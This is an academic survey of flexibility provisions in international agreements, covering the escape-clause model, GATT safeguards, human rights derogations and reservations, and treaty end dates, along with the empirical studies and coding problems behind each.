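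The governments agree on the penalty for using the escape clause before trade begins. Because the model makes the two countries identical, both want whichever penalty, up to K, makes the agreement most valuable. Rosendorff and Milner leave unequal countries to later work but expect such countries to disagree. A government easily captured by lobbies would want a low penalty, while one that can resist them would want a high one.

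### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose the pressure to defect is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10, and losing the agreement means losing future gains worth 8. For example, each period of cooperation could be worth 2 more than a period of tariff war, and the government could value each period at 80% of the one before. The future gains are then 2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.64 + ..., which add up to 8.

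Without an escape clause, the formula requires a discount factor above 10/12, or about 0.83. This government's is 0.8, so the threat of permanent retaliation doesn't stop it from breaking the rule when the pressure exceeds 8. The table shows what the government does in an average period when it has an escape clause.

| Price of escape | Keeps its promise | Pays and escapes | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
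| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Just under 8 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 9 | 80% | 0% | 20% |

With a penalty of 0 for using the clause, the agreement is perfectly stable but restrains nobody. With a penalty of 6, the government escapes in 40% of periods and never breaches, because even at a pressure of 10 it would rather lose 6 by escaping than 8 by ending the agreement. With a penalty of 9, it never uses the clause. Under a pressure of 9.5, for example, it would breach and lose 8 rather than escape and lose 9.

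An escape clause that looks stricter can make an agreement much shorter-lived. The government keeps its promise 80% of the time whether the penalty for using the clause is 9 or just under 8. The other 20% of the time, it accepts the lower penalty and returns to the agreement, but at the higher penalty it breaches and the agreement ends. With a 20% chance of breach in each period, the agreement has about an 11% chance of surviving ten periods if only one government is tempted to breach, and about a 1% chance if its partner independently faces the same odds.

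The fixed cost of 8 is a simplification. In the full model the cost depends on the price, because parties value an agreement less when they keep escaping from it. Rosendorff and Milner show that a consistent value of K exists and that, if the price is low enough, cooperation can last however little governments care about the future.

That last result is weaker than it sounds, because paying the price and escaping counts as cooperation in the model. If the government in the example valued each period at only half of the one before, it would lose 2 from the end of the agreement. The price could then be no higher than 2, and the government would escape in at least 80% of periods. The agreement would survive but do little to open markets. The model gives good reason to prefer a moderate price to a prohibitive one when governments are fairly patient, but its results are less encouraging when they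 are not.

### Do states use cheap escapes more?

The model predicts that states will use an escape less often the more they must give up to use it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) allows a rough check because it gave governments several ways to protect an industry. Under Article XIX, its safeguard clause, they had to prove serious injury and then compensate the exporting countries or accept retaliation. Antidumping duties, which fall on foreign goods sold below their normal price, required no compensation.

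Rosendorff and Milner report that governments invoked Article XIX 150 times between 1950 and 1994, against more than 2,000 antidumping actions from 1970 onward. (Their annual rates for Article XIX imply nearly 170 uses, so the total is approximate.) Bown (2002) finds a similar gap from 1987 to 1994. Governments imposed 18 measures under Article XIX in that period, while 1,586 antidumping investigations led to more than 700 definitive measures.

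The same pattern appears inside the United States. In the early 1980s, firms there filed an average of 92 antidumping and anti-subsidy complaints a year, as many as all the cases under the American safeguard law from 1975 to 1990. Only 13 industries won import protection in those safeguard cases.

Governments also pressed exporting countries to limit their own sales through "voluntary export restraints". Exporters often accepted, because scarcity let them charge more for each unit and the alternative was usually an antidumping duty. The higher price compensated exporters at the expense of the importing country's consumers, not its government.

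These counts fit the prediction, but they do not show that the compensation requirement caused the difference. Wendy Hansen and Thomas Prusa, who compiled the American figures, argue that firms chose antidumping complaints because those were more likely to succeed. Rosendorff and Milner reply that safeguard petitions failed because governments disliked having to compensate other countries. That is plausible, but a higher standard of proof for safeguards would produce the same record even if no compensation were required.

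Countries adopted only eighteen safeguard measures in eight years, but they were getting protection by other means. Bown draws the lesson that a low count alone doesn't show that countries are keeping their promises. An escape clause may be rarely used because compliance is easy, because the clause is too burdensome to use, or because an easier way out is available.

Exchange-rate agreements offer an example of each extreme. Under the postwar Bretton Woods system, a country could devalue its currency in a "fundamental disequilibrium", although larger devaluations needed the approval of the International Monetary Fund. Even economists could not define that term precisely, and Rosendorff and Milner argue that its vagueness led to frequent use of the escape clause and limited real cooperation. Europe's later Exchange Rate Mechanism became steadily less tolerant of such adjustments as its members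 moved toward a single currency, and in 1992 Britain and Italy left it. Their departure resembles the bottom row of the table, but two systems are too few to test a theory.

### From compensation to proof

By the 1980s many GATT officials had concluded that the safeguard clause was too burdensome to use. They preferred it to antidumping duties and voluntary export restraints, but governments were avoiding it. In the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), governments banned voluntary export restraints and agreed that a country using the safeguard clause would owe no compensation and face no lawful retaliation for the first three years.

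Rosendorff and Milner take this as evidence that designers adjust the penalty for escape when they have set it too high. Krzysztof Pelc, a political scientist who studies trade law, counters that proof that a country's circumstances qualified had replaced compensation as the main restraint on escape. In *Making and bending international rules*, he treats this as one case of the general problem of allowing necessary flexibility while preventing its abuse, and finds that rule designers in very different settings arrive at similar solutions.

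If a state must pay to use an escape clause, any government willing to pay can use it, whatever its reason, so nobody has to examine the reason. Requiring proof instead allows governments in the right circumstances to escape even if they could not afford to pay, but someone has to judge the facts.

Suppose that a tribunal in the invented example could measure political pressure and allowed free escape only when the pressure was above 6. The government would escape in 40% of periods, the same share as at a price of 6, but would not have to pay. On these assumptions, requiring proof of pressure is better than charging for escape.

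But a tribunal cannot observe political pressure directly. It can observe only things that often accompany pressure, such as falling sales and closed factories. If the tribunal wrongly refused half of the requests made when pressure was above 8, the government would breach in 10% of periods. A standard of proof that genuine cases often fail to meet therefore has the same effect as a price set too high.

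Something like this may have happened at the WTO. University of Turku's *The commitment/flexibility tradeoff in trade agreements* points out that the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body overturned many safeguard actions. It argues that the safeguard clause therefore failed as an outlet for protectionist pressure, and that weaker flexibility has made cooperation among the major trading countries harder to sustain. This sequence fits the theory well, but the standard of proof probably doesn't explain all of the WTO's troubles, since governments have had other reasons to quarrel with it.

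The correction matters for coding because a clause that requires no compensation may still burden the state that uses it. COIL's questions about approval and proof would capture that burden. A coder who looked only for compensation would wrongly conclude that today's safeguard clause imposes almost no burden in its first three years.

### Which treaties contain escape clauses?

Rosendorff and Milner expect escape clauses wherever domestic pressure is strong and hard to predict. They think this describes trade and exchange rates but not arms control, because the public and interest groups are less involved in arms control and the military can often shape a treaty during negotiations. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, most of the SALT agreements on strategic weapons and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty have no escape clause, though some of them allow withdrawal.

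Another possible reason for the gap is that temporary escape from an arms treaty can have lasting effects. The damage from a two-year tariff mostly ends when the tariff does, but a country that suspends an arms treaty for two years may return to it with weapons it acquired in the meantime. States might therefore reject temporary escape from arms treaties even if domestic pressure were just as unpredictable there as in trade. Rosendorff and Milner acknowledge that a proper test across subjects was beyond the scope of their article.

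In early figures from Barbara Koremenos, escape clauses were more common in human rights agreements than in economic ones, the reverse of what someone who had read only about trade would expect. Her random sample of 149 agreements, cited in the conclusion of the *Rational Design* project (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal 2001), found escape clauses in 24% of human rights agreements and 5.4% of economic ones.

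The figures do not refute the model, because "economic" is a broad category. Koremenos's later COIL sample contains no trade agreements, and if the early sample also left them out, the 5.4% covers loans, investment and commodities. Most economic agreements also have end dates, so a government that dislikes the terms can often wait for the agreement to expire, whereas human rights treaties rarely expire. The comparison does show that a theory built on tariffs cannot be assumed to apply to every treaty that involves money.

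### Do escape clauses lead to deeper promises?

If escape clauses work as insurance, states that have them should be willing to promise more. The legal scholar Alan Sykes argued that officials negotiating with their own careers in mind will refuse a concession they fear may become a political disaster, but will agree to more concessions if the government can suspend them later.

Rosendorff and Milner reach a similar conclusion starting from Fearon's problem. Parties that can escape later have less reason to fight over the initial terms, because those terms no longer fix everyone's share forever. A government also has less reason to bargain for a one-sided clause when it doesn't know whether future shocks will make it the one asking for relief. This resembles the legal idea of efficient breach, in which people sign contracts more readily if they know they can pay damages and get out when performance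 becomes too expensive.

For several years, scholars had little evidence for this argument. Kucik and Reinhardt pointed this out in 2008 in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, noting that scholars had still applied it repeatedly to the GATT and the WTO.

This claim is hard to test. If countries with escape clauses also make deeper tariff cuts, the clauses may have encouraged the cuts, but governments that had already decided on deep cuts may equally have demanded the clauses. To tell these explanations apart convincingly, researchers need differences in access to flexibility that do not result from the wish to make deep commitments.

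Depth is also difficult to measure. WTO members promise to keep each tariff below a ceiling, but many charge far less than the ceiling. Trade economists call this gap binding overhang. A country with a 40% ceiling and a 15% tariff can more than double the tariff overnight without invoking any clause. *How States Ration Flexibility* (2011) reports that most members could raise their tariffs significantly before breaking their obligations, while others have almost no room to do so.

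The safeguard clause hardly matters for a country with a large overhang, because its tariff ceilings are so far above the tariffs it charges that it can raise them without breaking its commitments. A coder who recorded only that two countries belong to the WTO and may use the same clause could therefore miss most of the difference between them. The Paris Agreement raised the same difficulty because countries choose their own targets.

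*How States Ration Flexibility* argues that governments don't secure as large an overhang as they could because both obtaining flexibility and using it have drawbacks. A country that insists on a high ceiling has to give up something else in the negotiations. This counts against the view that states can grant themselves flexibility without giving anything up, at least when they negotiate with other states.

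### Norms, power and habit

The Rational Design project tested its conjectures in eight studies, and the results mostly supported those on flexibility. Koremenos and colleagues report support for the uncertainty conjecture in all five studies that addressed it, for the distribution conjecture in three out of four, and for the numbers conjecture in the only study of it. The exception on distribution was James Morrow's work on prisoner-of-war treaties, but he found that states could attach reservations, a form of flexibility that the framework had overlooked.

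Duffield (2003), in *The Limits of "Rational Design"*, was not persuaded by this record. One of the five studies that support the uncertainty conjecture, by Rosendorff and Milner, is mostly a formal model. Other contributions to the project examine private firms' choices among existing arbitration services, or the timing of trade negotiations, rather than treaty design. Duffield judged that at best two or three of the eight contributions could test the framework systematically.

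Measurement is the more serious problem for the uncertainty conjecture. The framework gave contributors no method for measuring uncertainty, and many simply noted that it was present. As Duffield remarks, one can presumably always find some uncertainty in international relations. If every case counts as uncertain, any flexible treaty confirms the conjecture, so five successes out of five are weak evidence for it. A real test would measure uncertainty before anyone looked at the clauses, then compare treaties where it was high with treaties where it was low. COIL takes a step in that direction by coding cooperation problems separately from treaty clauses.

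In *Driving with the Rearview Mirror* (2001), the political scientist Alexander Wendt complains that the project left out some explanations of design, both rivals to its own and others that lie deeper in the causal chain. One of these explanations is that states sometimes follow a "logic of appropriateness", doing what they think is proper for a state like them without calculating the consequences. Wendt expected this to produce rigid rules on human rights, and observed that no human rights treaty makes an exception for mass murder.

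Koremenos and colleagues answer with the figures of 24% and 5.4%. Human rights treaties have more escape clauses than economic ones, but they should have fewer if norms made them rigid. This counts against the broad version of Wendt's claim, but not against a narrower one, because derogation clauses typically list rights that a state may never suspend, even in an emergency. Unpredictable emergencies may explain why states include such a clause, while moral conviction explains why it protects some rights from suspension. A coder who records only whether a treaty has an escape clause will miss these limits.

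The project's organizers concede more about power. They say they gave it little attention because the formal literature had no compelling results on it, and that later work could add it to the framework. They also deny that leaving it out distorts their findings, since they see no reason why power should be correlated with uncertainty or the other causes they study. Duffield, writing two years later, disputes this, arguing that a strong state can pay or pressure others into accepting its preferred terms, so power affects how severe a distribution problem is. This seems right about distribution, but the objection weakens the conjecture about uncertainty less, because an import surge can surprise a powerful government as much as a weak one.

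It is hard to tell whether negotiators chose a clause by design or out of habit. Duffield notes that states often reuse an existing institution to avoid the effort of building a new one. Koremenos and colleagues accept that institutions are "sticky" and that their history matters, but reply that copying an arrangement that has worked is itself rational design. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a clause that negotiators copied without thinking looks the same in the text as one they copied after careful study.

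The history of the safeguard clause shows how hard it can be to choose among these accounts. Canada had an antidumping law in 1904, and the United States created the first safeguard clause in 1947. Rosendorff and Milner report that the GATT followed American practice closely, "largely at the United States' insistence". They suggest that democracies want escape clauses because unexpected shocks can make their leaders lose an election. But the record would look the same if a powerful state had exported its own domestic law, or if negotiators had copied the nearest available text. To choose among them, researchers would need cases where the explanations predict different clauses, such as a treaty among democracies that the United States did not help to write.

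## Who uses derogations and reservations, and why?

Only about one in five governments in an emergency derogates from human rights treaties, though almost all would if the risk of retaliation by other states were all that mattered. A government that raises tariffs under a trade safeguard hurts foreign exporters, whose own governments may demand something in return, but one that suspends freedom of assembly mostly hurts people in its own country, so no other state has an obvious reason to penalize it. Many governments that don't derogate restrict rights anyway, so the puzzle is why some announce it.

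### How a derogation works

Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine notified the United Nations under Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights that it was imposing a curfew and restricting movement within the country and across its borders, according to the International Law Association's final report on human rights in emergencies. Article 4 is an escape clause that permits such restrictions within limits. The Mine Ban Convention, which Ukraine later tried to suspend, has no comparable clause.

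A state may derogate from the ICCPR only in a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", and it must officially proclaim the emergency. It may restrict rights only as far as the situation strictly requires, and may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. It can never suspend seven of the rights, including the right to life, freedom from torture and slavery, and freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The state must also tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has suspended and why, and notify them again when the derogation ends.

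The Human Rights Committee added to these conditions in 2001, when it declared that states may not suspend the court procedures that protect the seven rights and asked governments to attach the relevant laws to their notices. The Committee can question a derogation when it reviews a country's regular report or hears an individual's complaint. Other parties may also challenge a derogation, but they have rarely done so.

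*Human rights treaty derogation and COVID-19* (Comstock, 2026) traces Article 4 to a British proposal in negotiations that ran from 1947 to 1952. The United States and the Netherlands preferred general limitation clauses, which let a state restrict a right for certain public purposes without suspending it. The final covenant contains both kinds of clause. Its articles on movement, expression and assembly allow restrictions to protect public health, so a government facing an epidemic can often limit these rights without derogating, which makes the evidence from COVID-19 harder to interpret.

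### Coding the notices

In *Emergency and Escape*, Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss (2011) coded derogations from the ICCPR and from the European and American human rights conventions. Their list has 586 instances by 33 states. For each country and year, they recorded whether any derogation was in force, what share of the notices named the suspended rights, and what share gave an expected duration. They also recorded how many years each derogation lasted.

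Counting the years a country spent under derogation is a better guide to how long its people lived under suspended rights than counting notices. Peru alone accounts for 264 of the 586 instances, because its constitution limits a state of emergency to 60 days and each renewal produced another notice. Israel filed one open-ended derogation in 1991 that was still in force when the study ended. Counted in years, the totals are 21 for Peru and 17 for Israel.

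Explaining why states derogate also requires identifying the emergencies in which they could have derogated but did not. Otherwise, a peaceful country that never needed to derogate would look the same as a violent one that chose not to. To find these emergencies, coders searched the US State Department's annual human rights reports for declared and undeclared emergencies, and consulted at least three more sources when a report mentioned none. Between 1977 and 2007, states belonged to at least one of the three treaties in 3,555 country-years, of which 1,193 included an emergency. States derogated in about 20% of those emergency country-years.

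The codes for information are cruder. On average, about 89% of a country's notices in a given year named the rights it had suspended, and 86% gave a time. These figures can be high even though legal scholars and the Human Rights Committee have long complained about brief, vague notices, because a notice that names one article in a single sentence earns the same credit as a detailed account. The International Law Association adds that governments often file weeks or months after declaring an emergency. To measure how much a notice helps outsiders, a coder would need to record the delay, the detail and the attached laws separately.

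### A signal to voters and judges

Hafner-Burton and colleagues argue that governments derogate mainly for an audience at home. Suppose violent demonstrations break out in one region, and the government files a derogation notice suspending free assembly there for twelve months. The notice supports the government's claim that the threat is real and the restriction lawful, so voters and judges may give it the benefit of the doubt. If the police later break up meetings in another region, or the ban continues into a second year, critics can show voters and judges that the government has exceeded the limits in its notice.

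That later exposure is the closest thing to a penalty for derogating. A government that fears neither elections nor courts gains little by accepting it, because it can violate the treaty without telling anyone. The theory therefore predicts that the governments under the most scrutiny will derogate most.

The results support this. The researchers counted a country as a stable democracy if it had scored at least 7 for six years running in the Polity dataset of political regimes, which uses a scale from −10 to 10. They also recorded whether a court could rule on the executive's actions. The table converts their estimates into odds relative to a stable democracy with such a court, which is set at 1. The estimates allow for differences in political violence, population, income and the time since a country last derogated.

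| Institutions | Relative odds of derogating in an emergency |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy, court can review the executive | 1 |
| Other regime, court can review the executive | 0.45 |
| Other regime, no such court | 0.27 |
| Stable democracy, no such court | 0.14 |

Surprisingly, stable democracies without such courts (the bottom row) were no more likely to derogate than other regimes without them, and the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Elections alone do not seem to lead governments to notify the UN of a derogation. A court that can strike down an emergency measure gives them a more immediate reason to do so, because they may soon need a legal defense.

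The variable records only whether a court has the formal power of review, so the label "strong courts" is too generous. Judges in Sri Lanka in the 1980s and Russia in the mid-1990s had that power but deferred heavily to the executive. If courts matter because governments fear losing in them, such cases should weaken the measured relationship, and the true effect of an independent court may be larger.

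The content of the notices also fits the theory. Among states that derogated, stable democracies were about 10 percentage points more likely than other regimes to name the suspended rights and about 7 points more likely to give a duration. Countries with reviewing courts were about 30 points more likely to give a duration, but no more likely to name the rights. Hafner-Burton and colleagues found no sign that countries derogated to impress the United States or the European Union, at least judging by the aid they received and their levels of trade. Nor did it matter how many human rights treaties a country had joined, or whether it had recently begun to democratize.

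Britain's government faced the kind of exposure that the theory describes. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it derogated so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. The home secretary told the public that if he got it wrong, his head was "on the block". The House of Lords (then Britain's highest court) and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled the derogation invalid because it applied only to foreigners.

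Long derogations are harder to explain. If voters and judges stop believing in an emergency that never ends, accountable governments should avoid derogating year after year. But Colombia, Israel, Turkey, Venezuela and the United Kingdom, all stable democracies whose courts had powers of review, derogated for at least five years. Hafner-Burton and colleagues point out that all five faced severe violence, that some of the threats came from abroad, and that Colombia filed separate short notices for separate crises. Turkey also narrowed its derogation, lifting restrictions in several provinces in 1991 and restoring all but one of the suspended rights in 1992. These explanations are reasonable, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the exceptions and concede that their theory does not explain every one.

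The study also does not measure whether voters who hear of a derogation become more patient, or whether judges rule differently. It shows which governments send notices, but a government might derogate simply because its lawyers insist on it. That would produce much the same pattern without any signal to the public.

### What governments do while rights are suspended

A government can file a derogation notice that meets every formal requirement and still torture its prisoners. *Do governments mean business when they derogate?* (Neumayer 2013) compares violations of rights that states may suspend with violations of rights that they may not, using a global sample of ICCPR derogations from 1981 to 2008. If the treaty works as its drafters hoped, violations of the rights that states may not suspend should not rise during a derogation.

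Violations of the protected rights did rise in autocracies, as did violations of the rights that states may suspend. Anocracies, regimes between democracy and autocracy, violated some rights of each kind more often. Democracies showed no statistically significant change in either. Neumayer concludes that the covenant fails to safeguard the protected rights in the countries where they are most at risk.

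That conclusion is sound as a description, but derogation may not have caused the abuse. Governments derogate during wars and uprisings, when autocrats would probably become more violent whether or not they filed a notice. The result for democracies is also a little odd, because a democracy that derogates has announced that it is restricting rights, and one would expect at least those rights to suffer. Perhaps the restrictions were too narrow or too short to show up in country-level ratings.

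The two studies are still fairly consistent. Governments that answer to voters and courts derogated more often and, as far as the ratings show, did not use derogation as an opportunity for wider abuse. Autocracies derogated less often, and treated people worse when they did. A coder who recorded only that two states had invoked Article 4 could not tell these situations apart.

### The pandemic

COVID-19 gave researchers an unusual test, because nearly every government faced the same threat at the same time. *Pandemic Pass?* (Chaudhry, Comstock and Heiss 2024) reports that more than 100 countries declared emergencies, but only 23 states derogated from the ICCPR. The share of emergencies that led to a derogation was similar to before, but the list of countries that derogated changed.

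Guatemala filed 18 notices and Peru 17, together more than a third of the 92 in that study's country table. Ethiopia, Thailand and Togo also derogated, while the Nordic countries, usually among the strongest supporters of human rights treaties, did not. The same study elsewhere gives a total of 115 notices up to June 2021, and Comstock counts 102 up to February 2021. Researchers agree on how many states derogated but not on how many times they did so, possibly because they count extensions and renewals differently.

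Comstock tested the older explanation on daily data. Countries with weaker civil liberties before the pandemic were more likely to derogate, whereas countries with weaker political rights were less likely to. Respect for the rule of law, the closest equivalent to the earlier measure of courts, had a positive but statistically insignificant association with derogation. States that had derogated before were about twice as likely to do so again. Regime type mattered somewhat, but not enough to predict which 23 states derogated.

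Limitation clauses probably explain part of the change. A government that wants to detain suspects without trial usually has to derogate, but one that closes theaters and bans large gatherings may be able to rely on the public health exceptions in the ordinary articles. The Nordic governments may have thought derogation unnecessary. The International Law Association considers that emergency measures taken without a notice of derogation must meet a standard of necessity at least as strict as those taken with one, and possibly stricter. A government coded as not derogating may therefore have ignored its obligations or accepted them in full.

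Habit and domestic law also mattered. Peru was still filing notices because of its 60-day rule, and a statute in the Dominican Republic requires derogation. The use of derogations also varied by treaty. By early May 2020, half of the 24 parties to the American Convention had suspended guarantees under it, compared with 21% of the parties to the European Convention and 8% of the parties to the ICCPR, according to figures cited in *Rethinking Derogations from Human Rights Treaties* (Helfer 2021).

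Comstock argues that governments followed the lead of the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO issued 277 public responses to the pandemic between January 2020 and February 2021, and each one was associated with a rise of about 30% in the likelihood that a state would derogate. Global deaths also predicted derogations, but a country's own cases, deaths and protests did not. Guatemala's first notice cited the WHO's declaration of an international emergency.

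The evidence explains when states derogated better than it explains which states did. The WHO's output on any given day was the same for every country, so it cannot explain why Guatemala filed a notice and Denmark did not. WHO statements, deaths, lockdowns and derogations all surged in the spring of 2020, so it is difficult to isolate the influence of the statements. Comstock also found no clear link between derogation and public confidence in the WHO. Guatemala, for example, derogated although only 35% of Guatemalans expressed confidence in the organization.

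### Did derogating states behave better?

*Pandemic Pass?* compares derogating and non-derogating states among 139 countries over the first 69 weeks of the pandemic. The derogating states imposed stricter measures. At the start, for example, they had a 73% probability of closing public transport, 23 to 25 percentage points higher than other states. This at least suggests that governments that announced restrictions meant to impose them.

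The clearest difference in restraint was in time limits. Derogating states had an 86% to 89% probability of imposing emergency measures without problems over end dates, compared with about 66% for other states. They were also 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to avoid discriminatory measures altogether, but that difference was uncertain and had disappeared by June 2021. The study found no measurable difference in how well the two groups respected the rights that no state may suspend. Its abstract, which credits derogating states with respecting those rights, is more favorable than its results.

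Chaudhry and colleagues offer a sensible explanation for the mixed record. Ministers and diplomats write the notice, but police officers with little training in treaty law enforce the curfew. A central government can control when a measure ends more easily than how police behave. The researchers also stress that their results are descriptive. A government that already planned short, limited measures would give up little by derogating, so the notice may reveal its intentions without changing them.

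*Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), by the same three researchers, examines countries where democracy was eroding. These countries were more likely than others to derogate, which is in tension with the idea that derogation is a habit of secure democracies. Those that derogated were less likely than the rest to adopt abusive and discriminatory policies, although the notices did not always protect people from abuse or keep the media free.

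Their measure of backsliding is based on the severity of rights violations during the pandemic, so any finding that backsliding states abused rights more is partly true by construction. The comparison between backsliding states with and without a derogation is less affected, because all of those states are classed as backsliding.

Helfer responded to the pandemic by proposing reforms in five areas, which he calls embeddedness, engagement, information, timing and scope. Embeddedness concerns the link between derogation and domestic institutions. Few constitutions mention derogation, so officials can declare an emergency without anyone asking whether they should notify the UN. A law like the Dominican Republic's would make notification routine but also less informative, because readers can learn little about a government from a notice that every government has to send.

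### Reservations: the clause and the act

A derogation should end with the emergency, but a reservation lasts until the state withdraws it. States attach far more reservations to human rights treaties than to economic ones, and human rights treaties also tend to have vaguer wording. Koremenos and Hong (2012), in *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, ask whether this makes them "meaningless scraps" of paper or states chose both features deliberately.

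A researcher studying who enters reservations, and why, has to distinguish a treaty's clause on reservations from a state's decision to enter one. If more than 170 states have joined a treaty, the clause has the same coded value for all of them, but each state decides whether to use it.

Counting reservations is the simplest way to measure their use, but even a count requires judgment. States attach reservations, understandings and declarations to their ratifications, and scholars often group these as RUDs. An understanding usually states how a government reads a provision, and may change nothing. But the Vienna Convention's definition of a reservation covers any qualifying statement "however phrased or named", so a coder can't rely on the title. For example, a "declaration" that a government will apply an article only where it is consistent with domestic law is a reservation.

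A count of reservations also doesn't measure their scope or severity. One state might enter three reservations to minor paragraphs, on the housing of young prisoners, compensation for wrongful convictions and the licensing of broadcasters. Another might enter a single reservation, accepting the whole treaty only as far as its constitution allows. The second state has fewer reservations but has given up much less of its freedom. To capture this, a coder would record which provisions each reservation affects, then judge whether it narrows a duty or removes it. Recording the provisions is mostly clerical, but judging the effect requires some knowledge of the state's domestic law, because a sweeping reservation may matter little in a country whose constitution already protects the same rights.

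In *'Reserved Ratification'* (2018), McKibben and Western compiled the reservations that states entered to human rights treaties registered with the UN. They found that governments use different kinds of reservations depending on the difficulties ratification would cause for the executive. Classifying reservations by type is more informative than counting them, because two governments with the same number may be protecting themselves from different things.

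### Good faith or evasion?

Scholars disagree about whether reservations are a sign of good faith. Some think they are, because a government that intends to comply checks the treaty against its own laws and enters a reservation where the two conflict, while a government that intends to ignore the treaty can sign the whole text without checking. Others argue that reservations weaken the obligations and damage the human rights system, because a state gets credit for joining without accepting the parts that would have changed its behavior.

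Neumayer (2007), in *Qualified Ratification*, tested these views on six core human rights treaties. Liberal democracies should enter more reservations than other countries if reservations come from governments that take human rights seriously, and fewer if reservations are a means of evasion. He found that liberal democracies had more reservations, understandings and declarations than other countries.

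This is good evidence that reservations are not mainly a tool of repressive governments, but weaker evidence that they are harmless. Even if a democracy is sincere in telling its partners that it will not change a law, people affected by that law still lose the treaty's protection. Liberal democracies also tend to have legislatures and courts that examine treaties before or after ratification, so their governments may file more statements out of legal caution, including many with little practical effect.

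Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky (2020), in *Reserving Rights*, shifted attention from the states that make reservations to the text of the treaties. They expected reservations to cluster on demanding provisions, meaning those that create strong, precise obligations and require domestic action. They tested this by coding reservations to each provision of ten human rights treaties, instead of giving each state one total per treaty, and found the pattern they expected. Reservations to any particular provision are rare. A later version of the data contains 1,013 reservations in 77,821 observations, about 1.3%.

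That pattern is consistent with both sides of the argument. A conscientious government would enter reservations to provisions that require changes it cannot yet make, and an evasive one would enter them to provisions that might constrain it. In either case, vague provisions would attract few reservations because they require little. A treaty with no reservations may therefore be one that everyone accepts or one that requires almost nothing. The number of reservations is hard to interpret until a researcher has also coded how demanding the obligations are.

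States are less likely to ratify demanding treaties, even after accounting for reservations. If governments could easily use reservations to escape any difficult obligation, demanding treaties would not deter them. Reservations evidently reduce the burden of joining without removing it, perhaps because legislatures, courts or other states notice when a government tries to exempt itself from the core of a treaty.

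### Objections and second thoughts

Other parties can object to a reservation, but in a human rights treaty an objection has little legal effect. The treaty normally still applies between the two states without the disputed provision, which is roughly what the reserving state wanted. The objecting state also gains nothing from being free to deny its own people the same right.

An objection can still embarrass the state that made the reservation. Eldredge and Shannon (2022), in *Social Power and the Politics of Reservations and Objections*, regard objections as a potentially powerful tool for the states that use them. Coding objections could also help measure how serious a reservation is, since one that draws a dozen protests is probably more serious than one that draws none. The measure would be biased, though, because a government may not object to an ally's reservation and may never examine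 a small country's.

There is some evidence that pressure leads states to withdraw reservations. *Social Pressure in the International Human Rights Regime* (2024) studies reservations to the nine core human rights treaties and links their withdrawal to pressure from other states and from the committees that periodically review each country's record. This result is more hopeful for critics of reservations than Neumayer's, because it suggests that a state can join on reduced terms and later accept the full obligation. But the governments most responsive to pressure may be those that were already planning to reform, and withdrawing a reservation changes little if the law behind it was obsolete.

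COIL's figures stop at each agreement's entry into force, so they miss later withdrawals. A researcher who used them to judge what states are bound by today would include some reservations that governments dropped years ago. To avoid this, a dataset needs to record at least the date each reservation was entered and the date it was withdrawn.

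## Why do states set end dates and plan to renegotiate?

An end date affects every party at once, unlike derogations and reservations, which change what one state owes. Most agreements in the COIL sample have an end date. *(Re)discovering the continent* notes that these end dates seem to contradict a common view in international relations, that states make their promises credible by making it hard for themselves to back out. Koremenos argues that a short promise can be more credible than a permanent one when the parties don't yet know who will gain from it.

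### Four ways to reopen the terms

Limited duration, scheduled review, amendment and renegotiation have different effects when the parties do nothing, and they require the consent of different parties.

| Provision | If the parties do nothing | Whose consent is needed | What a coder should record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited duration | The agreement ends, unless the text renews it automatically | Usually every party's, to continue past the date | Length of the term; whether extension is automatic |
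| Scheduled review | The terms stay the same | None to hold the review; any change needs a separate decision | Interval; subject; whether the parties must consider changes |
| Amendment | The terms stay the same | Every party's, or that of a stated majority | Voting rule; whether a change binds those who opposed it |
| Renegotiation | The old terms continue until they expire, if they ever do | That of every party the new terms will bind | Whether the text plans it; whether and when it happened |

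A treaty can continue past the number of years stated in its text. Most bilateral investment treaties, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors, have an initial term of ten years. After that, either state may leave or ask for new terms, but the treaty doesn't necessarily end. Coding the duration as "ten years" would treat a minimum commitment as a maximum.

Many treaties combine these provisions. The 2013 Minamata Convention on Mercury requires a review of some annexes after five years and regular evaluations of whether the treaty works. It also has procedures for amending the text and adding annexes. Laurens, in *A springboard or a safeguard?*, looked for such tools in 1,137 environmental agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015. About 55% set out a way to amend or add to the agreement, and 38% provide for monitoring, which includes periodic reviews. About a quarter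 have none of the tools she coded, though their parties can still amend them under the Vienna Convention.

Laurens distinguishes end dates and planned renegotiation from escape and withdrawal clauses, which give a single state more freedom. Parties that change a treaty together may instead make its obligations stricter.

### A trial period

Koremenos set out the argument for end dates in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). In her model, two states expect to gain from an agreement but don't know how the gains will be divided, and they can find out only by trying it. They can sign either one long agreement or a short one followed by a second that reflects what they have learned.

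In an example with invented numbers, an agreement yields 100 a year in total. One state will get 70 and the other 30, but neither knows which it will be. Under a two-year agreement, one state gets 140 and the other 60. If they instead sign for one year and then renegotiate to an equal split, the totals are 120 and 80. Before the agreement starts, each state expects 100 on average either way, but the shorter agreement narrows the range of outcomes. A risk-averse state will accept the burden of a second negotiation to get that narrower range. The second negotiation is worth more to it when the possible division is more uneven.

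An end date keeps the state with the better terms from blocking renegotiation. Under a permanent agreement, the state receiving 70 a year could refuse to discuss new terms, and the other would have to accept 30, withdraw or cheat. When an agreement expires, the state receiving 70 gets nothing unless the other signs a new one. The state receiving 30 also knows the bad terms will end, which gives it a reason to comply until then.

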